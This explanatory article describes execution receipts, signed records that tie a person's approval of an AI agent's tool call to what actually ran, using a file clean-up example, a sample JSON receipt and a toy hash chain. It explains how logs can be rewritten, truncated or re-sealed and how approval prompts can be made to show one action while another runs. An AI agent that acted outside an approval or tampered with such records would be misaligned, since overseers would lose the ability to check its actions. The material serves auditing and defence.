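# Execution receipts: records that link a human approval to what an AI agent actually ran

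## What is an execution receipt, and what does an approval record leave out?

An execution receipt is a signed record that links a person's approval of an AI agent's action to the run that followed. It contains a fingerprint of what the person approved, identifies what the computer executed, and records how the run ended and what it changed. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can delete files, change database rows or send messages as well as write text. Many agents ask a person for approval before taking a risky step. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. The run is a separate event from the approval, so a record of the approval does not show what the agent actually ran.

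The wider purpose of such records is to make agents auditable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states as a principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an autonomous agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Receipts cover one narrow part of this, the link between a human decision and what the agent then did.

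### From proposal to execution

An agent's action starts as a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one accepts, and the model outputs a request to use one of them. In Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, *Handle tool calls*, the request consists of the tool's name, the input and an identifier that is later used to match the result to the request.

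A separate program then reads the request and performs the operation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The code usually runs in the developer's application, but for a few tools, such as web search, it runs on Anthropic's servers. The output goes back to the model, and the loop continues until the model produces no more tool requests.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how the company's agent software gets approval before running a tool. A developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels customer orders, as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the software records an interruption instead of running it, and gives the application the pending call and the saved state of the run. The application can store that state if the review takes time. Once it has a yes or no, it resumes the run from the saved state. If the call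 was approved, the tool then runs on the current files and databases, which may have changed since the model made the call.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four parties to an action: the owner of the task, the agent that proposes an operation, the tool side that turns the proposal into a concrete request, and the backend that executes the request and reports a status. All four can do their parts correctly without any of them listing everything that changed.

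### The clean-up script

Suppose an agent that manages a company's file server proposes to run `cleanup.sh`, a script (a short program in a text file) that deletes old files. The argument `--older-than 30d` limits deletion to files more than 30 days old, and the prompt limits the action to the folder `/srv/exports`. This structured description of the program, arguments, target and permitted resources is called the action manifest. A person reads it and approves the action.

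The approved script runs with the approved arguments and deletes 214 files in `/srv/exports`. It also deletes 3 files in `/srv/invoices` that nobody agreed to delete, because the export folder contains a directory link (an entry that looks like a subfolder but leads to a folder elsewhere) and the script follows it. The script still ends with exit code 0, which conventionally means that a program met no error.

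No one attacked the system. The person's approval was limited to `/srv/exports`, but nothing on the server enforced that limit. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the security firm Wiz of similar approvals in deployed software, where a link led somewhere other than the dialog showed.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar example involving a database. An application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from pending to paid. The update succeeds, but it also sets off a trigger, a rule stored in the database that runs automatically when a row changes. The trigger inserts a notification that the application never approved. The backend reports success, which is accurate for the update but leaves out the notification. Rereading the invoice row would confirm the requested change but would not reveal the notification.

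### What two log lines leave open

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) defines a log as a record of the events in an organisation's computing systems, made up of entries that each concern one event. For the clean-up, the server's log might hold an entry that reads "approved", with a name and a time, and a later entry that reads "command succeeded". A reader will naturally infer that the two are connected, but neither entry records a connection.

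The approval entry gives the file name `cleanup.sh` but does not identify the file's contents, which can change while the name stays the same. The success entry does not record which approval the command ran under. If the agent asked once and ran the script twice that afternoon, the log holds one approval and two successes, and either run could be the approved one. Close timestamps make a connection likely but do not prove it. Even when both entries refer to the same script, "succeeded" reflects only the exit code, not what happened to the invoices.

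A more detailed approval record can still leave out what ran. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), a design for governing agents, has a record for human checkpoints that contains the actor, the decision, the workflow's identity, the timing and the source. It keeps the records made around the tool run separate, and both feed into a larger certificate of the action. An auditor who wants to know which bytes ran, or which files they touched, has to look in those other records, and needs something in both that shows they belong together. Kodathala and colleagues also point out that in some designs the agent itself writes the text of the approval prompt, so the person approves a description of the call rather than the call itself.

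An approval may not match what the agent runs, for several reasons. The content may change, as when someone edits `cleanup.sh` after the approval. The script may stay the same while its surroundings change, as when a colleague adds the directory link during the wait. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe the general case, in which an approval that was valid when issued no longer authorises the action because facts, evidence, policy or authority have changed. The software may also repeat a step after a restart, so that one approval covers two runs. Or the action may never wait for the decision, so that a refusal arrives too late. Studies have found gaps of this general kind in much of what they examined. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, judged 56 of 66 benchmark tasks open to a change between one step and a later step that relied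 on it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that none of six widely used agent frameworks reliably held back every effect during a pause, a cancellation or a time-out. Kodathala and colleagues found that what executes could change after approval in four of the eight agent runtimes where they could measure this.

The clean-up case can happen without any of these faults. If the link had been in `/srv/exports` for years, the right script would have run once, after the decision, in an unchanged environment, and its effects would still have differed from those the person approved. The two log lines would look the same as those from a harmless run.

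### Hash, signature and receipt

A receipt uses hashes so that a program can check what a reader would otherwise have to guess. A hash, also called a digital fingerprint, is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash, according to the *message digest* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The manifest hash is the hash of the action manifest. An approval record that contains it refers to one exact text, so `--older-than 30d` and `--older-than 3d` cannot be mistaken for each other. The manifest has to include the script's own hash to fix the script's contents as well as its name. The executed artifact, meaning the exact script, binary, query or request that ran, gets a hash in the same way, and anyone who has kept a copy of the file can recompute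 it years later.

European rules for remote payments offer a precedent for linking an approval to a specific action. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the code that authorises a payment must be linked to the amount and payee that the payer sees, and changing either makes the code invalid.

A hash alone does little against someone who can rewrite the log, because that person can alter the manifest and compute a new hash to match. Receipts therefore carry a digital signature. The signer, the party that vouches for the record, computes the signature using a secret number called a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature provides evidence of who signed, assurance that the data have not changed since, and non-repudiation, which means that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. It does not guarantee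 that the signed statement is true. If the signer falsely records that the script touched only `/srv/exports`, the signature is still valid.

An execution receipt is a single signed record that combines the manifest hash from the approval record with the execution record of what ran, how it ended and what it touched. For the clean-up, it would link an approval of deletions in `/srv/exports` to 217 deletions, three of them in `/srv/invoices`, provided the recording software could monitor the second folder.

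The word "receipt" has no settled meaning in this field. *Notarized Agents* (2026) traces its use for agent actions to several projects from 2024 to 2026 that made different design choices, including whether the agent or another party signs. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents as they run, requires one record with the action, the decision, any approval, the outcome and a signature that a reader can verify offline, which comes close to the definition above. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines a receipt more narrowly, as signed proof that a log has registered a given statement. Such a receipt could show that a claim about the clean-up entered a log, but not that the claim was correct.

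### Preventing, detecting and proving

People can easily expect more of a receipt than it can provide, because "the agent did only what the person approved" can be a rule to enforce, a fact to check or a claim to defend to a sceptic.

Enforcing it requires a control that acts before or during the deletion. The server could have run the script under an account with no right to change `/srv/invoices`. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that stores the approved call and executes only that call, so nothing can be substituted later. On its own, the gateway would presumably still have run the approved clean-up script despite the link. For databases, Zhang and colleagues' EffectMatch goes further. It holds the changes in an open transaction, compares them with the approved ones, and undoes everything if they differ. In a comparison on 206 public business tasks, it preserved every clean execution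 and prevented every incorrect commit that they tested. Deleted files can't be recovered unless someone arranged for it beforehand, for instance by making a backup. The receipt for a run is complete only after the run ends, and it cannot restore the three invoices.

A manifest hash can also be used for prevention, which may be one source of the confusion. A program can recompute the hash just before executing a call and refuse to proceed if the manifest has changed since the approval. This check is separate from the receipt, and a system can issue receipts without it.

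Somebody can detect a mismatch after the run by comparing the permitted resources in the manifest with the touched resources in the execution record. Here, the comparison shows that the agent touched files in `/srv/invoices` that the manifest didn't permit. The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, can make this comparison for its own purposes with unsigned logs, if they are detailed enough and it trusts its own staff and machines. The receipt supplies both records and shows which approval belongs to which run.

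Proof is harder, because it has to convince somebody who does not trust the operator. Suppose the three invoices belonged to a customer, who now wants to know whether a member of staff approved their deletion. The operator has an interest in the answer. It also owns the server and the log, and perhaps holds the signing key, so it could have dropped an entry or rewritten the whole log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets out the evidence that an operator needs when it claims that its logs are complete and tamper-proof. Someone must check the signatures, and the chain that links each record to the one before, against keys and a checkpoint (a note of the log's earlier state) that another party holds. To test completeness, someone must compare the log with a record that the agent does not write. Even then, the comparison cannot reveal missing events that no second record covers. The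 log is also only tamper-evident, which means that others can detect a later alteration but nothing stops the operator from making it. Birkholz and colleagues accept the same limit for their supply-chain logs, where transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable".

Current agent software does little of this. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and found, from their own reading of the programming interfaces, that none produces an approval record that a third party can verify. So even if the operator in the example had protected the invoices by strictly limiting the script's account, it could have offered only its word about who approved what. A verifiable record would still carry over any fault in the approval itself. Khan treats establishing whether a recorded approval really came from the human operator as a separate obligation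 on whoever deploys the system.

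## What must a receipt contain to tie an approval to a run?

A receipt needs about a dozen fields to describe the approval and the run. It needs one more to let a reviewer check that the two are connected, a hash of the approval record stored inside the execution record. Only one of the five published designs compared below requires that hash.

### The approval half

To confirm which action a person approved, a reviewer recomputes the hash of the stored manifest and compares it with the hash in the approval record. This works only if the program that made the original hash and the one that recomputes it turn the manifest into the same bytes. JSON, a common text format for structured data, allows the same content to have its fields in a different order or extra spaces, and either difference changes the hash. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), which proposes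 that users sign in advance what an agent may do, therefore sets out one canonical form. Software sorts the fields by name, removes optional spaces and uses a single encoding for accented characters. Without such a rule, a reviewer could mistake a difference in formatting for a change in the action.

The approver field shows who decided, so it should identify one person. A shared login such as `admin` shows only that somebody with the password approved. The signature on the receipt may not identify the approver either, because the signer may be software. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) makes this distinction in a section titled "Who signed is not who approved".

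The decision field records refusals as well as approvals, so that a reviewer can find a run that went ahead after being refused. Nelson also wants denied calls logged because an unusual pattern of them can be an early sign that somebody is manipulating the agent.

A logged approval does not show that the run waited for it. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* adds a field for this. Its value is "pre-execution gate" if the system could hold the action until the person answered, and "observe only" if the evidence arrived after the action. Two more values cover runs that other software controlled. When the paper's test system ignored this field, the share of actions it correctly allowed, blocked or sent for review fell from 100% to 91.7%. The test scenarios aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

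The time of the decision lets a reviewer check that the approval came before the run and had not expired. Clocks on different machines can differ, so Nelson takes the time from an outside time-stamping service and recommends allowing a difference of up to five minutes.

The last field on this side is a hash of what the approver saw on the screen, with a copy kept elsewhere. The prompt may be inaccurate even when the manifest is accurate. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* cites research in which attackers made the prompt show one action while the agent executed another. Nelson's draft partly covers this by having the user review the operator's instructions and sign a hash of them. But in one variant, the user reads a plain-language summary that is not included in the metadata listed for the record.

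### The execution half

The artifact hash identifies the bytes that ran. If it equals the script's hash in the manifest, nobody changed `cleanup.sh` between the approval and the run. For programs, Nelson instead hashes a map of what the program can do, and that hash changes when the program gains or loses a capability. An edit that made the script delete newer files would presumably leave the map unchanged, but it would change a hash of the file itself.

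The arguments need their own field, because the artifact hash covers only the script.

The executor's identity covers the software, machine and account that performed the run. Under AARM, a receipt should name the human user, the service account, the agent instance and the permissions they held at the time. In the clean-up, the permissions would explain how the script was able to delete anything in `/srv/invoices`. A receipt in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) also records who delegated the task. Nelson includes an optional fingerprint of the model's name, version, standing instructions and configuration, so a reviewer can tell if the operator swapped the model after the approval.

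Start and end times distinguish two runs of the same script. They also narrow down which file changes could belong to a run.

The exit state shows how the run ended: success, error, refusal, time-out or unknown. The clean-up ended in success, so the receipt needs a separate field for touched resources. AARM similarly distinguishes a tool's output from its effect on the surrounding systems, and calls the distinction critical. But the outcome it requires in a receipt includes only the execution result and any error details, so a receipt for the clean-up could meet that requirement without mentioning the invoices.

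A receipt's list of touched resources may omit any that the recorder cannot observe. The receipt should therefore also include the recorder's observation boundary, which is the set of resources and channels in which it can detect every change.

### The hash that links them

The execution record contains the hash of the whole approval record, which is different from the manifest hash. Suppose the same person approves the same clean-up on Monday and again on Tuesday. The two manifests are identical and have the same hash, so the manifest hash alone can't show which approval a run relied on. The approval records contain different times and serial numbers, so their hashes differ.

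A simpler system might write a shared identifier, such as `ap-0412`, in both records, but this wouldn't reveal later changes to the approval. Somebody with access to the approval database could change the permitted folder from `/srv/exports` to `/srv` after the invoices disappeared, and `ap-0412` would still link the run to the altered approval. If the execution record contained a hash of the original approval, the altered one would no longer match it. To hide the change, the person would also have to alter the execution record and obtain a new signature for it. Identifiers can also repeat, for instance when a database restarts its numbering. They are still convenient for searching, and Nelson gets both benefits by using the hash of each authorisation's contents as its identifier.

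The hash also shows that the approval record was written before the execution record, because nobody can compute the hash of a record that does not exist yet.

A hash protects only the data used to compute it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a format known as Acta, which includes an optional reference for showing that two control systems evaluated the same action. The reference is a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permissions required and the time. It omits the action's arguments, so a request to delete files older than 30 days and one to delete files older than 3 days could share a reference if they carried the same time.

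The link also doesn't stop an agent from using an approval twice. Two execution records can contain the same approval hash, though a reviewer who searches for duplicates will find them. Schrock's *EP Authorization Receipts* goes further and has the system consume each authorisation exactly once.

### The clean-up receipt in full

The manifest that the person approved might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

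```json
{
  "program": "cleanup.sh",
  "program_hash": "sha256:2e77...b95c",
  "arguments": ["--older-than", "30d"],
  "target": "/srv/exports",
  "permitted_resources": [
    { "path": "/srv/exports", "change": "delete" }
  ]
}
```

The system stores the manifest separately. The receipt contains its hash:

```json
{
  "receipt_id": "r-0193",
  "approval": {
    "approval_id": "ap-0412",
    "manifest_hash": "sha256:5b0c...e21f",
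    "display_hash": "sha256:c83a...07d4",
    "approver": "staff-118",
    "decision": "approved",
    "decided_at": "2026-09-14T14:02:41Z"
  },
  "execution": {
    "approval_hash": "sha256:91fd...6ab3",
    "opening_entry_hash": "sha256:d406...1c8e",
    "artifact_hash": "sha256:2e77...b95c",
    "arguments": ["--older-than", "30d"],
    "executor": {
      "agent": "file-agent-2",
      "host": "fs-01",
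      "account": "svc-files"
    },
    "started_at": "2026-09-14T14:31:07Z",
    "ended_at": "2026-09-14T14:31:19Z",
    "exit_state": "success",
    "exit_code": 0,
    "touched_resources": [
      {
        "path": "/srv/exports",
        "change": "delete",
        "count": 214,
        "file_list_hash": "sha256:a15b...93f0"
      },
      {
        "path": "/srv/invoices",
        "change": "delete",
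        "count": 3,
        "file_list_hash": "sha256:70ce...4d2a"
      }
    ],
    "observation_boundary": ["/srv"]
  },
  "signature": {
    "algorithm": "Ed25519",
    "key_id": "recorder-fs-01",
    "value": "b8e1...52c7"
  }
}
```

The reviewer can recompute `approval_hash` from the `approval` block. She then sees that the artifact hash equals the `program_hash` in the manifest and that the arguments match, so the approved script ran with the approved arguments. However, the second entry under `touched_resources` records a change in `/srv/invoices`, which the manifest does not permit. The recorder watched everything under `/srv` but nothing outside that boundary, so the receipt provides no evidence about files elsewhere on the server or data the script might have sent over the network.

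The signature covers everything in the receipt except the signature block, so software must remove that block before checking the signature. Farley warns that emptying the block instead of removing it produces different bytes, so a genuine receipt would fail the check.

### One entry before the run and one after

Software that writes its record only when a run has finished will miss runs that crash. If the file server lost power after the script had deleted 90 files, the log would contain only the approval, and an investigator could not tell whether the script had started.

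Two-stage writing leaves a trace of the interrupted run:

1. Before the script starts, the recorder writes an opening entry with the approval hash, the artifact hash, the arguments, the executor and the start time.
2. The recorder waits until the entry is safely on disk, preferably on another machine. If it cannot write the entry, the script does not start.
3. When the script ends, the recorder writes a closing entry with the hash of the opening entry, the end time, the exit state and the touched resources. It then has everything it needs for the signed receipt.

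After a crash, the opening entry has no closing entry. An investigator can tell from the opening entry that a run under this approval was about to start and which folders to inspect, but not whether the script deleted anything. The operator should then add a closing entry with the exit state "unknown" and leave the opening entry unchanged. A job that is still running also has no closing entry, so each open entry needs a deadline after which somebody checks it.

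*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* opens its record even earlier, before it asks for approval, and closes it with the outcome. Refused and abandoned actions therefore leave records too, and the design distinguishes proof of a completed run from proof of a pending, partial or absent one. In *AgentLedger PoB*, Dembowski (2026) likewise has the system check its policy before the run and write a record if the policy forbids the action. AARM requires a follow-up receipt when a postponed action gets its final decision or times out. The original and follow-up receipts track how the decision progressed, so they would not reveal a crash during the run.

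An opening entry alone shows very little. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a framework that checks each proposed action against the owner's rules and creates a receipt when the check ends, before the action runs. In its example, an agent wants to launch an advertising campaign, and the receipt records the decision as "Review" and lists human approval as an obligation still to meet. The receipt would be the same whether or not the person later approved the campaign, and whether or not it ran.

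Writing the opening entry in time also requires software that sits between the agent and its tools. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* tested its design on 96 recorded actions across four kinds of agent software, including some that report only after the fact. The system obtained about half of the expected stage records (0.516 on the paper's measure). With after-the-fact reporting, an operator can import a record of a run but cannot guarantee that every run left one.

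### What published designs require

The proposals by Nelson, Farley, Toraman, Schrock, Dembowski and xkumakichi are Internet-Drafts, working documents circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). They are individual submissions, not standards, and they change often. For example, the comparison uses Farley's April 2026 version, but Farley issued a newer one in August.

| Design | What it records about the approval | What it records about the run | Link between the run and a human approval |
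|---|---|---|---|
| AARM | Approver, decision and time, if a person was asked | Tool, operation, parameters, identities, result and errors | Names the approver in the same signed record, with no required hash of what the person approved |
| Delegation Receipt Protocol (Nelson) | User's signature over permitted and forbidden actions, a time window and the operator's instructions | Action type, hash of the action's data, destination and time | Every action entry contains the hash of the user's signed authorisation |
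| Acta (Farley) | No field for a human approver | Tool name, the policy's decision and time of issue | None |
| AgentBound (Kaul and colleagues) | Human approval as an obligation still to meet | Proposed action, policy judgments and decision, all before the run | None |
| *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* | Approver, decision, workflow, timing and source | Final result, evidence and closing status | Names the approver and groups the approval and outcome under one certificate |

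Only Nelson's protocol ties a run to a person's authorisation by hash, and that authorisation is usually broad. A user might sign a permission to delete files in `/srv/exports` for a month. Each clean-up would then carry the hash of that permission, although nobody had reviewed the individual run. For a single action outside the original permission, the user signs a narrower authorisation called a micro-receipt, which the system must log before the agent tries the action. A micro-receipt for the clean-up would tie the run to a specific approval, but the action entry would still omit the deleted invoices because the protocol doesn't require it to record the exit state or the touched resources.

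In Schrock's proposal, a named approver signs a single, exact action with a key that only the approver holds, before anything irreversible happens. *EP Authorization Receipts* describes this as complementary to Nelson's work on what a user delegates to an operator.

AARM and *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* record an approver's name alongside the run. A signature on the combined record could not show which parameters the approver saw, so the reviewer has to trust the software that combined them. AARM's requirements are minimums, so a developer could easily close this gap by adding a manifest hash and an approval hash, and still comply.

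### Keeping private content out of the log

A complete record of agent actions can easily duplicate the organisation's confidential data, because file names may contain customers' names and arguments may contain passwords. The published designs disagree about what to record. AARM requires every action's parameters in its receipt, along with the context accumulated in the session. Farley forbids raw prompts, tool arguments and API keys (passwords that programs use to reach a service), so no receipt for a call with arguments can fully follow both rules.

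The log can hold a hash of the arguments while the arguments themselves stay in a store with tighter access. Somebody has to keep that store for as long as the receipts matter. If the company loses the manifest, `sha256:5b0c...e21f` still shows whether two approvals concerned the same action, but not what the action was. Nelson's draft allows an operator to keep its instructions outside the log in this way, provided the user can check them against the hash on demand. The operator has to leave the text out before the user signs, because removing a field afterwards invalidates the signature.

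Previews can undo this protection. Farley's format has an optional field for the hash of a large input or output, and that field may include a preview of the first 256 characters. A short command containing a password would fit entirely in the preview, even though the draft bans this.

#### Guessing a value from its hash

Anyone can check a guess at a hashed value by hashing the guess and comparing the results, even though the hash function can't be reversed. If a log contains the hash of a four-digit invoice number, an ordinary laptop can try all 10,000 possibilities in well under a second. Someone with a list of customer names can test them against hashed file names just as easily.

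To prevent such guessing, the recorder adds a salt, a string of random bytes, to the value before hashing it. A guesser would then have to find the salt as well as the value. Farley requires a salt of at least 16 bytes for each protected field, which gives 2^128 possibilities, and recommends 32. The salt must be kept out of the log, in the same restricted store as the original value, because a guesser who could read it next to the hash could include it in each attempt.

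#### Showing one field and hiding the rest

Deleting a field from a signed receipt breaks the signature, so a company that expects to redact receipts has to prepare for it when it writes them. Farley's optional method uses a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one, called the root. For each protected field, the recorder computes

leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ {name, salt, value})

where SHA-256 is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". It then joins the results in pairs,

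parent = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

until one hash remains, and it signs a receipt that contains this root in place of the fields. The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a joined pair as a field.

Suppose the clean-up receipt protects four fields: the approver, the arguments, the deletions in `/srv/exports` and the deletions in `/srv/invoices`. The customer who lost the three invoices asks for evidence. The company discloses the fourth field with its salt, the leaf hash of the third, and the joined hash of the first two. The customer computes the fourth leaf hash, joins it with the third, joins the result with the hash of the first two, and compares the final hash with the signed root. A match shows that the invoice deletions were in the receipt when the recorder signed it. The customer learns nothing about the exported files or the approver. If the recorder had put all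 217 deletions in one field, the company could not have disclosed the invoice deletions without the others.

#### Deleting personal data

A receipt log is meant to ensure that nobody can quietly remove anything, but some people have a legal right to have their data erased, notably under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Cowper (2026) describes a log format that replaces the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the identifier, time and links to other records but drops the personal data. If the next record contains a hash of the whole original, as is usual in a hash chain, a reviewer can't recompute that hash from the tombstone and has to rely on the operator's account of what the original contained and why it was removed.

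With salted hashes, the company can avoid the replacement by deleting the customer's file names and the salt from the restricted store and leaving the log untouched. The hash remains and the signatures still verify, but nobody can test guesses against the hash, provided no copy of the salt survives in a backup. Farley adds that if a system derives its salts from one secret per person, erasing one person's secret must not affect anyone else's records. However, after the deletion, the clean-up receipt would still show that the script deleted three files in `/srv/invoices`, but the company could no longer prove which three.

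The approver's name is also personal data, but a receipt that hid it completely would not show who was responsible. The example therefore uses a staff number, `staff-118`, and the company can keep the table that matches numbers to names elsewhere, with separate access rules and a separate retention period. After the company deletes a former employee's entry, a reviewer can still see that the same person approved the clean-up and another action, but not who that person was. In a small team, the staff number, the times and the pattern of approvals might still identify someone, so deleting a name or a salt does not by itself make the log anonymous.

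## How is a log of receipts made tamper-evident?

A log of receipts is tamper-evident when each receipt carries a signature and the hash of the previous receipt, and when someone the operator doesn't control regularly stores the log's length and latest hash. The signatures and hashes reveal changes by people who lack the signing key. An operator that holds the key can rewrite and re-sign the log, and only the length and hash stored outside its control can reveal that.

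### A signature over fixed bytes

A signature, like a manifest hash, works only if the signer and the verifier turn the record into the same bytes. Nelson sorts all the fields by name. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) puts the main fields in a fixed order and sorts only the names inside the field that describes the action. Programs differ in how they write fractions, so Sahu recommends whole numbers of a small unit, such as cents, or plain text. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses deterministic CBOR, a binary format with strict rules for field order and numbers. A verifier that is more lenient than the signer may accept two different receipts as the same.

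Once the bytes are fixed, checking the signature reveals any change to a signed field by someone without the private key. If an employee edits the clean-up receipt to show 214 deletions instead of 217, the check fails. But the same employee could delete, copy or move the whole receipt, and every signature left in the log would still verify.

### A chain of four receipts

To protect the order of the receipts, the recorder adds a `prev_hash` field to each one. This field contains the hash of the previous receipt, and the signature covers the field. The result is a hash chain, an idea that goes back to *How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991).

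A toy hash function lets a reader check a chain by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of files the run deleted, and keeps the last three digits. A real hash covers every byte of the receipt and is far too long for anyone to find a second receipt that matches it. In this example, the log contains four receipts, and `r-0193` is the receipt for the clean-up.

| Receipt | Files deleted | `prev_hash` | Calculation | Hash of the receipt |
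|---|---|---|---|---|
| `r-0192` | 58 | 000 | 7 × 0 + 58 = 58 | 058 |
| `r-0193` | 217 | 058 | 7 × 58 + 217 = 623 | 623 |
| `r-0194` | 31 | 623 | 7 × 623 + 31 = 4392 | 392 |
| `r-0195` | 104 | 392 | 7 × 392 + 104 = 2848 | 848 |

Someone without the key changes 217 to 214 in `r-0193`. The verifier then computes 7 × 58 + 214 = 620, but `r-0194` contains 623. She finds an invalid signature on `r-0193` and a broken link at `r-0194`.

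If that person instead deletes `r-0194` from the original log, the three remaining signatures are still valid. However, `r-0195` now comes straight after `r-0193`, and the `prev_hash` in `r-0195` is 392, which doesn't match `r-0193`'s hash of 623. The verifier can therefore tell that the two receipts were not adjacent when the recorder wrote them. The hashes don't show how many receipts were between them, but a running number in each receipt would. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, numbers the rows of its log for this purpose, and its checker distinguishes between missing numbers, wrong links and altered rows.

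Finally, suppose the person deletes the newest receipt, `r-0195`, from the original log. The remaining hashes are 058, 623 and 392. Every link matches and every signature verifies, so the log looks intact to the verifier. No receipt refers to a later one, so she can notice the loss only if she already knows that a fourth receipt existed. This is a serious gap, because somebody would want to remove the newest receipts straight after an incident.

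### The Agent Action Receipts draft

Sahu's Agent Action Receipts draft specifies a signed chain of this kind in full. It is an individual Internet-Draft dated 16 August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027. According to Sahu, commercial macOS software already uses the format.

The log is a text file with one JSON receipt on each line. The signature covers up to seven fields, in this order:

1. `step_id`, an identifier that is unique within the log
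2. `action_id`, the kind of action, such as the name of a tool
3. `params`, the details of the action
4. `success`, which is either true or false
5. `ts_ms`, the time in milliseconds according to the signer's clock
6. `actor`, the names of the agent and the user (optional)
7. `prev_hash`, which every receipt except the first must have

The line also contains the signer's public key and the signature, which are not part of the signed bytes. The format is narrower than the clean-up receipt. It has no dedicated field for an approval hash or touched resources, so a developer would have to put both in `params`. The `success` field can't distinguish a time-out from an error or record that the outcome is unknown. One of the draft's test examples records a human approval on a separate line, linked to the previous line only by the chain.

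The draft's main novelty is that it computes the link, `prev_hash`, as the SHA-256 hash of the previous line's exact bytes, including its signature and any extra fields that the verifier doesn't recognise. The other drafts that Sahu compares rebuild the previous record in a standard form before hashing it, and some leave out its signature. Hashing the exact bytes lets a verifier check the chain without knowing how the signer arranged the fields.

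This choice has two side effects. Developers may add extra fields to a receipt, but the signature doesn't cover them, so only the hash in the next line protects them. The last line of the log has no line after it, so anyone can change its extra fields without leaving a trace. Reformatting the file, for example by adding a space after each comma, breaks the chain even though all the signatures still verify. Sahu therefore forbids verifiers to reformat a line before hashing it.

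For each line in turn, the verifier follows six steps:

1. Read the line as JSON.
2. Check that the required fields are present and of the right type.
3. Rebuild the signed bytes from the fields.
4. Check the signature with the public key on the line.
5. Check that the first line has no `prev_hash`, and that every later line has the hash of the line before it.
6. Check that the public key belongs to the expected signer, using a copy of the key from a source other than the log.

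The verifier must report where a failure occurred and must not skip a line it can't read, since somebody may have inserted that line. Without the sixth step, an outsider could invent an entire log, sign it with a newly made key and pass the other five checks.

The draft includes test data for developers. One test changes the name "alice" to "mallory" in the first of two receipts, and a correct verifier reports a signature failure at line 1 and a chain break at line 2. The altered clean-up receipt produced the same two errors.

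The whole procedure works offline because some of the intended users have no network connection. The draft therefore doesn't require any outside party, and Sahu acknowledges that verifiers will miss some problems as a result. A compromised signer can invent events, or edit the history and sign it again from any point. Actions that the signer never recorded leave no trace. Someone can also remove receipts from the end of the log. `ts_ms` is only the time the signer reports, so a wrong clock produces a wrong time with a valid signature. The draft also assumes that only one program writes to each log, because two programs writing at once would create branches and break the chain.

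### Re-sealing a chain after a deletion

The customer who lost three invoices has to consider that the operator may hold the signing key. The documentation of *halo-record*, an open-source package that logs agents' actions in a hash chain, warns that an operator can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain".

The four receipts are easy to re-seal. The operator removes `r-0193`, so `r-0194` now follows `r-0192` and gets the `prev_hash` 058. Its own hash becomes 7 × 58 + 31 = 437. The hash of `r-0195` becomes 7 × 437 + 104 = 3163, or 163 without the first digit. The operator then renumbers and re-signs these two receipts, which produces a valid log of three. A customer who receives only this file can't tell that a receipt was removed.

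Anyone who holds the chain produced by Brian Kuan's package can edit or reorder the records and then re-seal the chain by recomputing its hashes, because the hashes use no secret key. The documentation nevertheless claims that a chain proves that nobody edited or reordered the records, even when the operator holds it. The package's demonstration invites users to delete a line and watch the report detect the change, but this works only because the user doesn't re-seal the chain afterwards. Readers of brian_kuan's *Show HN*, the forum post that presented the package, raised this objection, and Kuan agreed with them that the protection depends on regular publication outside the vendor's control.

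A different method limits what an intruder can rewrite after breaking into the recorder. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, authenticate each log entry with a secret key that changes every time. After writing an entry, the machine computes

next key = hash(current key)

and destroys the current key. A trusted machine elsewhere knows the first key and can recompute all the others. An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds only the key for entry 1,001 and can't work backwards, so she can delete older entries but not forge replacements. She also can't cut the log short and write a valid closing entry at the cut, because that would need an older key.

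Schneier and Kelsey point out that no method can protect entries written after the break-in, because the machine then writes whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography doesn't prevent deletion either; preventing it requires a write-once disc or a paper printout. Their scheme also gives the customer little protection against the operator, who could keep a copy of the first key and forge every later entry.

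### Length, latest hash and time

Someone else must already hold a statement about the original chain to expose a re-sealed one. Sahu describes the minimum as a signed statement with the log's identity, the number of receipts and the latest hash, but leaves its format to a future version of the draft. For the example log, the statement would give a length of 4 and a latest hash of 848. The log without its last receipt has length 3 and hash 392, and the log re-sealed without the clean-up has length 3 and hash 163, so neither matches.

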